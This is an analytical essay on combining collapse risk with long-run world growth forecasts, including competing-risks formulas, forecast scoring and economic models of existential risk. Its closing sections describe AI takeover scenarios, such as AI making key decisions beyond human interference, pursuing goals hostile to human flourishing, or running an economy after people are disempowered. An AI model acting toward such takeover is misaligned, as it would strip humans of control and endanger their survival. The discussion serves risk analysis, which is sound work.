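Roodman's worked example uses a richer model than the one-variable equation he fitted to past GWP. Its economy invests in labour, capital, skills and technology. If all four inputs depend on output, the model has no steady state, and each input either grows to infinity in finite time or dwindles towards zero. With broadly plausible settings, the inputs usually grow to infinity.

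Roodman then added natural resources, by which he means the whole natural endowment, including safe water and the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Sunlight replenishes them and production depletes them. In simplified form,

yearly change in resources = regrowth rate × resources − depletion rate × output.

The simulated economy starts with plentiful resources, which increase while output is small. This increase brings the economic take-off forward by about a thousand years. Once the take-off begins, output rises so fast that depletion far exceeds regrowth. Production cannot continue without resources, so GWP crashes.

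Suppose resources regrow by 1% a year and production uses up 0.1% of them. Output can grow tenfold before depletion equals regrowth. This takes 116 years at 2% growth but only about nine at 30%, so explosive growth leaves people much less time to notice the problem and respond.

Roodman hopes the crash is unrealistic and does not treat it as a forecast. The model fixes the rate at which output harms the environment, whereas people adapt when circumstances change. They might, for example, switch to cleaner energy and use it to purify water and store carbon. He therefore concludes only that when a system grows faster the larger it gets, small differences build up and can make it shoot upwards or plunge. The simulation also shows that a model of accelerating growth can match the long rise of GWP without predicting endless growth, so the impossible infinity in the simpler version is not enough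 reason to reject all such models.

The model gives no probability of collapse, but it shows that an explosion and a collapse can be two stages of the same path. A world that hits a resource limit after nine years of 30% growth would not count as explosive in Davidson's tree, which requires more than ten years of such growth.

### Models in which richer societies buy safety

In the models so far, growth is dangerous because it uses up resources. Technology can also be dangerous in itself, and a richer society may be willing to give up more to protect itself. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2016, starts with a simple model that he compares to Russian roulette. Each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it kills everyone in that generation. Research is worthwhile,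 approximately, if

g > π/(1 − π) × v,

where v is the value of a period of life divided by consumption in that period.

The outcome depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is below 1, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, v, stays constant in Jones's version, and research that is worth the risk today stays worth it. If γ is 1 or more, v rises with income, and eventually even a tiny risk is too high. Suppose that γ is 2, a year of life is initially worth four times a year's consumption, and each year of research raises consumption by 2% with a 0.1% risk of death. People would then stop research once they were about four times as rich, after roughly 70 years.

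Jones's fuller model also allows research that saves lives. In it, people never give up growth altogether, but concern for safety might, for example, cut consumption growth from 4% a year to 1%. Only consumption growth slows, because GDP includes the growing output of safety goods. A correct GWP forecast could therefore still lead readers to overestimate what people have left to spend on things other than safety.

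Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask what growth does to humanity's chance of survival. Their subject is existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, which is much narrower than civilisational collapse. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β.

A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. The variable x is the share of this maximum that they consume, and they give up the rest for safety. The exponent α measures how fast the hazard rises with technology, β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it, and δ̄ sets its overall scale. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling A doubles the hazard as long as x stays the same. If people instead keep consumption at its old level and put the whole gain into safety, x halves and the hazard falls to half its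 original level.

Faster growth can lower the total risk because civilisation spends less time at each level of technology. The risk at any level is the annual hazard there multiplied by the number of years spent there. Adding this up over all levels gives

total risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

and the chance of surviving forever is e to the power of minus this total. Ten years at a hazard of 0.1% add 0.01 to the total, while five years add half as much. If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays where it is for good, and a catastrophe becomes certain in the end.

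Safety policy strengthens the effect. While people are poor, they accept new dangers in return for higher consumption. Once they are rich enough, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they reduce x quickly enough for the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. With faster growth, the safer period arrives sooner. The prospect of a richer future also gives people a reason to be more careful now.

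In their example, the hazard is about 0.1% a year in 2024, rises for about another 25 years and then slowly declines. The chance of surviving forever is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world would skip a decade of risk. The 2024 hazard comes from earlier work on climate economics, so the example illustrates the mechanism and should not be used as an estimate.

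A forecast to 2100 needs the risk of collapse before 2100, which can change in the opposite direction from the risk over all time. A ten-year jump removes the next ten years of the old path, but it also brings the first ten years after 2100 into the forecast period. If we solve the published equations with the same settings, the hazard in 2100 is about 0.14% a year, still higher than in 2024. The jump therefore raises the risk before 2100 by roughly 0.2 percentage points, even though it lowers the risk over all time. The long-run result alone doesn't justify giving fast-growth paths a lower chance of collapse this century.

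### When faster growth doesn't lower total risk

Faster growth lowers total risk only if the world is on course to become ever safer. In the model with policy, this requires γ > 1 and β > α. If γ ≤ 1, the hazard levels off or falls too slowly, so a catastrophe is certain at any growth rate, and faster growth can make it happen sooner.

Protective measures must also keep pace with technology. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, danger grows with technology, while safety improves on a fixed schedule, in proportion to (1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Speeding up dangerous technologies without also speeding up the ones that protect against them can have a similar effect.

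The result also changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of technological change raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the annual hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level of technology. If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel and speed doesn't affect total risk, as in Jones's roulette model and his later *The A.I. Dilemma*. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Gan (2026) draws the same distinction for AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, where a pause removes the danger from new advances for as long as the pause lasts, but not the danger from existing systems.

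With a good policy response, faster growth can reduce risk even when ζ is above 1. Under the settings of the earlier example, it does so for any ζ below 5, provided people are already making sacrifices for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this benefit because it treats all safety measures like monitoring wastewater for diseases, which covers any number of risky experiments at once. But protective equipment, for example, costs more with every additional laboratory.

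The weakest assumption is that a single planner weighs consumption against danger for the whole world. Carl Shulman made this objection to an early version of the paper, according to the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Competing countries and companies may each accept risks that they would collectively reject. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh says in a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), that developers profit from powerful technology, while much of the benefit of making it safe goes to rivals and future generations.

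Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. They write in the abstract of the newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against assuming that stagnation is safe, but much weaker support for the claim that growth at 30% a year is safer than growth at 2%, because rivalry and slow institutions matter most when technology changes quickly.

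### Choosing between a fixed hazard and one that depends on growth

To decide how to model each cause of collapse, a forecaster can compare its annual hazard in a given year, such as 2070, on the slowest and fastest growth paths in the forecast. If the hazard would be about the same on both, a fixed hazard is enough. If it would differ, and the forecaster can say what it depends on, such as the remaining stock of a resource or the speed of technological change, the growth model should calculate it. If growth seems likely to affect the hazard but could either raise or lower it, the forecaster can give each growth path its own probability of collapse and show the results for both directions.

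The table shows how much the choice can matter if growth rates of 1% and 4% a year are equally likely for 75 years, the total chance of collapse is 9%, and a collapse leaves no output at the end of that period.

| Assumption | Chance of collapse with slow growth | Chance of collapse with fast growth | Average GWP, as a multiple of today's | Share of surviving worlds with fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
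| Fixed hazard | 9% | 9% | 9.6 | 50% |
| Growth adds to the danger | 2% | 16% | 9.0 | 46% |
| Growth buys safety | 16% | 2% | 10.2 | 54% |

A fixed hazard of collapse removes the same share of worlds from every growth path, so it doesn't change the forecast for worlds that survive. A hazard that depends on growth changes which worlds survive, and therefore the forecast for them. If growth raises the hazard, slow-growing worlds make up a larger share of the survivors. The choice between a fixed and a growth-dependent hazard matters more for a forecast that includes explosive growth, because the fastest path contributes most of the output and so largely determines the average.

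The formula for the hazard matters more when growth is fast. If the hazard is proportional to the size of the economy, ten years of 30% growth raise it from 0.1% a year to about 1.4%. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also try a more cautious formula, in which the hazard of extinction rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles. If each doubling of the economy adds 0.02 percentage points, the same ten years raise the hazard from 0.1% to only about 0.18%. There are no data from a world economy growing that fast to show which formula is better, so the forecaster should try both.

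Survey estimates such as the superforecasters' 9% already reflect the growth respondents expected. A forecaster who makes the hazard depend on growth should therefore scale it so that the chance of collapse, averaged over all growth paths, matches the chosen total. If the growth model already produces collapses from a cause such as resource depletion, the forecaster must remove that cause from the separate estimate, or the forecast will count it twice.

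## Combining the risk of collapse with the growth forecast

The quickest way to combine a growth forecast that assumes no collapse with a separate probability of collapse is to scale the forecast's probabilities. If P is the probability of collapse by 2100, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each growth outcome by 1 − P and adds collapse as a new outcome with probability P, so the total is still 100%.

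Davidson's 2021 tree is a suitable test case because its probabilities assume no collapse, as he confirmed in the online discussion *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). The table scales its probabilities down by 9% and 20%, the 2022 tournament's medians for a catastrophe, which stand in here for the probability of collapse. The 20% is above the 4% to 14% estimated earlier for collapse itself.

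| Outcome | No collapse | 9% chance of collapse | 20% chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | 28.1% | 25.6% | 22.5% |
| Significant increase | 7.2% | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| Exponential growth | 23.8% | 21.7% | 19.1% |
| Sub-exponential growth | 40.9% | 37.2% | 32.7% |
| Collapse | – | 9.0% | 20.0% |

Even the larger adjustment lowers the probability of explosive growth by less than six percentage points, which is small compared with Davidson's range of 15% to 60%.

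Scaling assumes that collapse is equally likely on every growth path. A forecaster who doubts this can give each outcome its own chance of survival. Scaling also assumes that any collapse before 2100 rules out the growth outcome, which is wrong for explosive growth. A boom in the 2050s meets Davidson's definition even if the world collapses in 2090. Exponential growth depends on the average over the whole period, so a late collapse can rule it out. Scaling therefore lowers the probability of explosive growth too much.

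### Explosive growth and collapse as competing risks

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a patient can die before the event they are studying. In *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality*, for example, HIV patients may abandon treatment or die, and those who die can no longer abandon it. Statisticians call such events competing risks. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes them as two exits from a single starting state, each with its own hazard. For a growth forecast, the starting state is a world that has had neither explosive growth nor a collapse.

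Let e be the yearly hazard of explosive growth and c the yearly hazard of collapse, and suppose that both are constant. The chance that neither has happened by time t is

exp(−(e + c)t).

For explosive growth to come first and to start in a short interval dt around time t, neither event can have happened before t, and explosive growth must then begin. The probability of this is

e × exp(−(e + c)t) dt.

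Adding up these probabilities from the start of the forecast to year T gives

P(explosive growth first, within T years) = e/(e + c) × (1 − exp(−(e + c)T)).

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the two events happens within T years. The fraction e/(e + c) is the chance that explosive growth happens first.

This example uses e = 1.6%, c = 0.29% and T = 74, for the years 2027 to 2100. The value for c comes from the tournament experts' 20% chance of a catastrophe. The value for e is Clancy's estimate for transformative AI, meaning AI that profoundly changes society and the economy, and reflects opinions from 2023. Such AI might not produce growth of 30% a year, so the results illustrate the method and are not a forecast. Davidson's 28% would correspond to a hazard of only about 0.45%.

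The chance of explosive growth or collapse by 2100 is 1 − exp(−0.0189 × 74), or 75%. Explosive growth comes first in 85% of those cases, so the chance that it happens before any collapse is 64%. A forecaster who ignored collapse would get 1 − exp(−0.016 × 74), or 69%. Multiplying that 69% by the 81% chance of reaching 2100 without a collapse gives only 56%.

All three figures are correct answers to different questions.

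- **69%** is the chance of explosive growth by 2100 if no collapse occurs.
- **64%** is the chance that explosive growth starts by 2100, allowing for the possibility that a collapse prevents it.
- **56%** is the chance that explosive growth starts by 2100 and that no collapse occurs before or after it in that period.

The gap between 64% and 56% consists of worlds that boom first and collapse later. The full set of possibilities, with rounding, is as follows.

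| What happens by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Explosive growth, and no collapse | 56.0% |
| Explosive growth, then collapse | 7.8% |
| Collapse first | 11.6% |
| Neither | 24.7% |

The 64% is the relevant probability for whether explosive growth occurs at any point this century, but the 56% is more useful for estimating GWP in 2100, because a boom in 2050 adds little to output in 2100 if civilisation collapses in between.

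The mistake of ignoring the competing event is common in medicine. The usual method treats patients who die of something else as if they had merely left the study. *Kaplan-Meier survival analysis overestimates cumulative incidence of health-related events* (2018), a review that pools earlier studies, notes that this exaggerates the probability of the event being studied and that researchers seldom use the methods that correct it. The error becomes obvious with larger hazards. If c were 1% a year, separate calculations would give explosive growth a 69% chance and collapse a 52% chance. These can't both be the probability of that event coming first, because they add up to more than 100%.

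### What the formula leaves out

The exact figure depends on when explosive growth is likely to start. Suppose its total probability without collapse is still 69%. If it could only start around 2035, a collapse would have little time to prevent it, and the chance would be 68%. If it could only start around 2095, the chance would be 57%, close to the result of simple scaling. When hazards change over time, the forecaster can multiply each year's hazard of explosive growth by the chance that neither event has happened yet, then add up the results.

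The 56% also depends on the assumption that a boom leaves the hazard of collapse unchanged. If the hazard doubled once explosive growth began, the chance of a boom without a collapse would fall to 49%. If it halved, the chance would rise to 60%. The 64% would stay the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on anything after the boom starts. A sample tree in Karger and colleagues' 2022 proposal for better forecasts of existential risk sensibly allows for this kind of link. Its numbers, which are only illustrative, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 higher in worlds where growth has exceeded 15% by 2045 than in otherwise similar worlds where it hasn't.

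Davidson's definition requires the boom to last more than ten years, while the formula counts a boom as soon as it starts. At a hazard of 0.29% a year, about 3% of booms would end in collapse within ten years, which lowers the 64% to 62%. But the formula also rules out explosive growth after a collapse. A world whose output halved in 2035 might recover quickly enough to have explosive growth by 2100, so the true probability could be slightly higher.

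The 69% is the chance of explosive growth in a world where collapse cannot happen. Unlike the other figures, it assumes that e would be the same in such a world. This may be false, because a military rivalry could raise the risk of nuclear war and also speed up AI research. The worlds that avoid war would then tend to be those with slower research.

For the lower hazards, which correspond to a 4% to 14% chance of collapse, the exact method gives a 66% to 68% chance of explosive growth, while multiplying by the chance of survival gives 60% to 67%. The choice of method therefore matters little when the chance of collapse is low, but matters more as it rises. Applied to Davidson's 28.1% with constant hazards, the exact method gives 26.9% for a 9% chance of collapse and 25.3% for a 20% chance. The scaled tree gives 25.6% and 22.5%.

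### The yearly chance of a break with the past

Clancy combines booms and collapses into a single hazard. He wanted to know how far ahead past trends remain useful for judging science policy, so he estimated the chance that the world leaves what he calls the current epistemic regime. This regime ends when the trends of the last century stop being informative, whether because AI transforms the economy, a nuclear war destroys civilisation, or the effects of policies become too hard to predict.

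His estimate has three parts.

- **Transformative AI, 1.6% a year.** Members of an Open Philanthropy panel gave probabilities from about 10% to about 45% for human-level AI by 2043. Over twenty years, these imply yearly hazards of 0.5% to 2.9%. Clancy's 1.6% gives a probability of 27.5% by 2043, the midpoint of the panel's range.
- **Extinction from other causes, 0.08%.** This starts from Ord's one-in-six estimate and leaves out the part due to AI.
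- **Another major economic break, 0.3%.** The economist Thomas Philippon found one break in the trend of productivity since the industrial revolution, in the 1930s. Clancy dates the start of that revolution to 1700, so this is about one break in 300 years.

The total is 1.98%, which Clancy rounds to 2%. At that rate, the world has a 22% chance of staying in the present regime until 2100.

Most of the 2% is not a risk of collapse, because four fifths of it comes from AI that might make the world much richer. A forecaster who used all of it for c would conclude that civilisation has a 78% chance of collapsing by 2100. The 0.08% is also a poor substitute for c, because Ord was not estimating the chance of an economic collapse. The 0.3% is based on a single event, and a break of that kind could raise growth as easily as lower it.

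Clancy compared his 2% with what the 2022 tournament implied. To measure the chance of a transformed economy, he used a question about whether world GDP would grow by more than 15% in any one year by 2100. According to Hadshar, the question compares each year's GDP with the highest GDP of any earlier full year, so a rebound from a collapse doesn't count until output is at least 15% above its old peak. This threshold is much easier to meet than Davidson's definition of explosive growth.

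The superforecasters' median for this question was 2.75%, and the AI experts' was 25%. Clancy added 0.9 percentage points for the superforecasters and 5.1 for the experts to cover human extinction from causes other than engineered pandemics. This gives a 3.65% and a 30.1% chance, respectively, of leaving the regime by 2100, or about 0.05% and 0.46% a year. When he used catastrophes instead of extinction, the yearly rates rose to 0.15% and 0.7%. The tournament therefore implies a yearly hazard between 0.05% and 0.7%, well below his own 2%.

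The top of that range is unreliable because the 25% comes from only five AI experts. When the organisers repeated the question in a survey after the tournament, the median of 23 AI experts was 5%. Using that figure lowers the top of the range from 0.7% to about 0.3%. The follow-up offered no rewards for good answers and involved no discussion, but the larger group is still a better guide than five people. The answers are also old. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups underestimated progress in AI, so their figures for rapid growth were probably too low.

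Adding the probabilities can also cause double counting. Clancy assumes that extinction and transformative AI are mutually exclusive, which is reasonable if each figure is the chance that the event comes first. But a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity can happen in the same century as a year of 15% growth. If the events overlapped completely, the experts' chance of leaving the regime would be 25% instead of 42%, and the yearly hazard would be 0.37% instead of 0.7%.

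Clancy gives two reasons for preferring a higher figure than the tournament's. First, forecasts to 2100 may be a poor guide to later centuries, but this reason doesn't apply to a forecast that ends in 2100. Second, the world could change in ways other than catastrophe or very fast growth, which is a good reason at any horizon. He also calls 2% the conservative choice because it gives more weight to near-term dangers and so strengthens the case against faster science, which he was testing. A growth forecast has no equivalent conservative choice, because a higher hazard of AI makes explosive growth more likely while a higher hazard of collapse makes it less likely. The forecaster therefore has to estimate each hazard separately.

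### Mean, median and low percentiles

A small chance of collapse affects some summaries of a forecast much more than others. In this example, the forecast without collapse is the normal curve from the growth survey that Davidson used, with a mean of 2.06% a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. A collapse is assumed to leave output per person in 2100 at half its present level, which is an average growth rate of −0.93% a year over 74 years. The table shows the combined forecast.

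| Average growth to 2100, % a year | No collapse | 9% chance of collapse | 20% chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 90th percentile | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Median | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 25th percentile | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10th percentile | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 5th percentile | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

With a 9% chance of collapse, the median falls by about 0.15 points and the 10th percentile by more than a point. The median moves so little because it depends only on how many outcomes lie below it, not on how bad they are. If a collapse left the world a hundred times poorer instead of half as rich, the median would be the same, but the 5th percentile would be much lower because it falls among the collapsed worlds.

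A more severe collapse lowers the mean, but how much depends on whether the forecaster averages growth rates or the size of the economy. The mean growth rate always falls noticeably as the collapse gets deeper. There is a limit to how far the mean size of the economy can fall, because a collapse can't destroy more than everything the world would otherwise have had. In this example, mean output per person in 2100 is about 6.2 times today's level without collapse, 5.7 times with a 9% chance of collapse and 5.1 times with a 20% chance. If collapse left nothing, the last figure would fall only to 5.0.

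The median can also jump when a forecast consists of separate outcomes. If the outcomes in Davidson's tree are ordered from slowest to fastest growth, the median is exponential growth, and it stays there with a 9% chance of collapse. With a 20% chance, collapse and sub-exponential growth together make up 52.7%, so the median moves to sub-exponential growth, even though the probabilities given survival are unchanged.

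### When a conditional forecast is more useful

For many decisions, a forecast that assumes no collapse is the better guide. A government choosing between two pension rules wants to know how they would work in a functioning economy, because neither will pay anybody after a collapse. Clancy's model shows exactly when this reasoning holds. He values each policy as

p^t × (value in year t if the regime lasts) + (1 − p^t) × (value in year t if it has ended),

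added up over all years, where p is the yearly chance of staying in the regime. If two policies lead to the same outcome once the regime has ended, the second term is the same for both and cancels when he compares them. He then needs no forecast of life after a collapse or a boom.

A conditional forecast can replace the growth part of an unconditional one, but the forecaster still needs the probability of survival because the factor p^t doesn't cancel. With Clancy's 2% annual risk of the present regime ending, a benefit in 2100 gets 22% of the weight it would have if the regime were certain to last. If collapse at 0.12% a year were the only danger, it would get 91%.

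The argument fails when a decision changes the risk of collapse. A forecast that assumes no collapse can't show any benefit from preventing one, so it would make money spent on pandemic defences or nuclear arms control look wasted. Clancy drops the assumption when he considers whether faster science could end civilisation. Such decisions need an unconditional forecast that shows how each option changes the chance of collapse.

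The case for conditional forecasts is stronger in contingency planning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that planners spend less effort on precise probabilities and more on plausible scenarios nobody has prepared for. It suggests asking how AI forecasts would change under different investment or diplomatic conditions, and choosing observable events that would force a revision, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. This approach helps planners decide what to prepare for, but dividing a limited budget between scenarios requires at least rough probabilities.

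If a forecaster publishes both the conditional and unconditional forecasts, along with the assumed probability and timing of collapse, readers can substitute their own estimates. Someone who thinks collapse has a 3% chance can combine that figure with the conditional forecast. This is harder with only the unconditional forecast, because the reader has to undo an adjustment without knowing how it was made.

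Clancy wanted the probability of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100 if the world stayed in the present regime. The biology experts' median was 10.25%, but their answers implied a 30% chance of leaving the regime, so he divided 10.25% by 70% and got about 14.6%. This is simple scaling in reverse, and it has the same flaw, because a pandemic could strike before the regime ends. Solving the competing-risks formula with constant hazards gives about 12%.

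*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is a good model for publishing conditional forecasts alongside an overall one, although its conditions are different speeds of AI progress rather than whether civilisation collapses. Economists put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14%. They expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year by 2050 in that case, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. A reader who thinks rapid progress is much more likely than 14% can see roughly how far to raise the overall forecast.

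### Scoring forecasts that a collapse would leave unscored

Forecasters usually improve by learning how wrong they were, but a sufficiently bad collapse would leave nobody to score their forecasts. This changes which answers earn the best scores. Suppose a tournament asks whether explosive growth will start by 2100, and penalises each forecaster by the squared difference between their probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Normally, forecasters do best by reporting their true belief, which is 64% for someone who accepts the hazards in the earlier example.

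If the organisers can calculate scores in 2100 only when there has been no collapse, the best answer becomes 69%. By then, 80.7% of possible worlds have avoided collapse, and 56.0% have both avoided collapse and had explosive growth (56.0/80.7 ≈ 69%). Paying forecasters as soon as the answer is known makes the distortion worse, raising the best answer to 72%. The organisers then also score worlds that collapse after explosive growth, but still miss those in which collapse comes first.

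The bias is greatest for a question about collapse itself. If nobody can score the answer after a collapse, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting a probability of zero, whatever they believe. If civilisation survived to 2100, the people who had dismissed the danger would have the best records whether the risk had been 1% or 50%, so those records would be no evidence that the danger had been small. The problem is less serious for milder collapses. If GWP halved, billions of people might survive, and some of them could still score old forecasts if somebody was still collecting the statistics.

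*Five years after AGI* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks how fast the world economy will be growing five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. When 32 people had answered, the median was 9.4% a year, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 3.9% to 23.3%. The forecast included a 3.1% chance of growth below −5%. That isn't an estimate of the risk of collapse, because a fall of 5% a year for five years adds up to only 23%, and forecasters have no reason to include a world in which nobody measures GDP.

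Karger and colleagues propose two ways to avoid the long wait for results. The 2022 tournament later used one of them, reciprocal scoring, which lets organisers score forecasters within days. This method removes the incentive to ignore scenarios in which nobody survives, but it can't correct a mistake that all the forecasters share.

The other approach is to find questions that will be answered within a few years and whose answers should change people's views about later events. Karger and colleagues rate a question by the gap between the average forecasts people would make after a yes and after a no, divided by how much the forecasters disagree in each case. In their sample tree, the chance of 15% growth by 2045 rises from 10% to 45% if AI does well on a particular programming test by 2030. The World Series question in their deliberately bad example doesn't change the forecast at all. Good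 early questions can help identify the forecasters who understand the path towards a boom or a collapse, but nobody yet knows how well success on them predicts accuracy about 2100.

Organisers can also ask about growth "provided that no collapse occurs" and cancel the question if one does. Forecasters then do best by reporting their true belief about growth without a collapse. The unconditional forecast has to combine this growth estimate, which people can eventually check, with a probability of collapse that they may never be able to check.

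## Deciding whether AI-caused collapse needs its own branch

A forecaster who adds collapse to a growth forecast can treat AI as one cause among many or give it its own branch. Soon after Davidson published his 2021 tree, a reader in the online discussion *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* was surprised that it didn't mention collapse, and suggested two ways to interpret the probabilities. They might be conditional on there being no collapse from any cause, and on AI not reshaping society in some way that unexpectedly prevents growth. Or they might exclude only collapses that have nothing to do with AI. In that case the tree would already include AI-caused collapse, either in Davidson's allowance for growth theories failing once machines replace all human labour or in his allowance for unanticipated bottlenecks.

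Davidson's answer in October 2021 differed from both suggestions. His probabilities exclude all collapses, including those caused by AI, but if AI reshaped society in a way that stopped growth, he would count that as an unanticipated bottleneck.

This answer makes it important to distinguish collapse from reshaping. Suppose AI systems come to make most decisions in government and business, and output stops growing because they don't aim for growth. As long as GWP stays above half its previous peak, this is stagnation, and Davidson's 25% for bottlenecks already covers it. If the same change disrupted food supplies and GWP fell by 60% for a generation, it would be a collapse, which the tree leaves out. Many estimates of the risk from AI cover both outcomes. Adding such an estimate to the tree without lowering the 25% counts the stagnation twice.

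Stagnation also fits badly into the bottleneck branch. Four fifths of that branch's probability goes to a significant increase in growth, which is reasonable for a shortage of computer chips but not for a society that has stopped growing. A forecaster who takes AI-driven stagnation seriously should give it a separate probability and group it with the slow-growth outcomes.

### Growth and danger from the same technology

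Uniform scaling lowers the probability of every growth outcome by the same proportion, so it treats collapse as equally likely whether or not anyone builds a virtual worker. That seems implausible for collapses caused by AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) observes that AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the same scenarios where it could raise living standards most. If he is right, uniform scaling leaves the probability of explosive growth too high and the probability of ordinary growth too low.

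In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner tie the two together even more closely. Their forecast tree asks four questions:

- Does transformative AI arrive, meaning AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task? (p₁)
- If so, does it take over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can't interfere? (p₂)
- If it takes over, do its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start? (p₃)
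- If they don't, is it unable to correct its goals when circumstances change or new dangers appear? (p₄)

A yes to either of the last two questions leads to what they call doom, which is human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Its probability is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

In this tree, growth explodes only if AI takes over, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow everything down. The probability of a growth explosion that benefits people is therefore p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄). The table gives this probability for five of the scenarios Growiec and Prettner describe.

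| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Doom | Growth explosion that benefits people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances Are Slim | 90% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 0.9% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10.5% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 6% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

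In the three middle rows, the risk of doom is between 15% and 20%, but the chance of a beneficial explosion ranges from 6% to 65%. Forecasters who agree on the total risk from AI can therefore need very different growth forecasts.

These illustrative numbers were chosen to fit risk estimates that well-known people have given in public, but Growiec and Prettner warn readers not to attribute the numbers for individual steps to those people. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey of experts on the four steps.

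Their claim that explosive growth requires a takeover also seems too strong. Owners of a company can leave nearly all its decisions to managers and keep the power to dismiss them, and it isn't obvious that an economy growing at 30% a year would be different. But the link between growth and danger doesn't depend on that claim, because AI that can do the work of most people can also do more damage than less capable AI.

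### Whether the boom or the disaster comes first

Jones uses two models that place the risk of extinction at different times. In the first, every year of using advanced AI adds to consumption and carries a small risk of extinction. In the second, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts the technology, and growth speeds up only if people survive. Only the first model can therefore produce decades of rapid growth followed by extinction.

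Growiec and Prettner include delayed disasters too. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of what people need might provide for them well until it discovers a technology that lets it leave out something essential, such as fresh water. Side effects of growth, such as pollutants whose danger nobody recognises at first, might also accumulate. Or the AI might stop working, leaving people with factories they can't operate or repair. That could cause a collapse without extinction, in a world much richer than today's.

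Such delays can be long. In their more cautious formula, humanity survives for about 60 years on average if consumption grows at 30% a year and the annual risk of extinction starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points each time consumption doubles. Most such worlds would meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth before going extinct, which a single figure for collapse by 2100 can't show.

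### Decisions about AI

Deciding whether to develop or restrict AI requires weighing the extra growth against the extra risk. Jones calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends mainly on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is close to 1, the limit is 35%. If γ is 2, it is 4.9%, and even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit at 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

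Growiec and Prettner find a much lower limit on acceptable extinction risk. With γ at 1.5, growth at 30% and future welfare discounted at 3% a year, their limit is a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. Jones's formula gives about 10% for the same γ, even with growth of only 10%.

Most of the difference comes from how much people in each model already value their lives. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption, based on estimates of what Americans would pay to reduce their risk of death. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that a year of life in their model is worth more than 400 years of consumption, so extra growth hardly matters. Their 0.28% is therefore far too cautious to use as a general limit. The disagreement doesn't affect the case for a separate branch, since both calculations need the risk with AI and the risk without it.

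### Output that grows without people

The risks discussed so far would end human life or wreck the economy. An AI disaster might instead leave output growing while people lose control of the economy or die. This is the strongest reason to separate AI from other causes of collapse, because a nuclear war or a pandemic would not leave behind an economy that could run without people.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), such an economy arises once AI and dexterous robots can do almost all the skilled work of building more factories, chips and robots. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) adds a financial condition, because people also fund investment with savings from their wages. The economy reaches "breakaway" when the income from machines and artificial labour can pay for further automation without those savings, after which growth no longer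 depends on people's work or money.

Growiec and Prettner's equations show why output might not fall in a disaster. Once machines can do everything, output is roughly proportional to the stock of computers, robots and other capital, and no longer depends on the number of people. The equation is the same whether the machines produce what people need or something of no use to them. If production continued after a takeover that went wrong, the chance of an output explosion would be p₁ × p₂. In the "Radically Agnostic" scenario that is 25%, about four times the chance of an explosion that benefits people.

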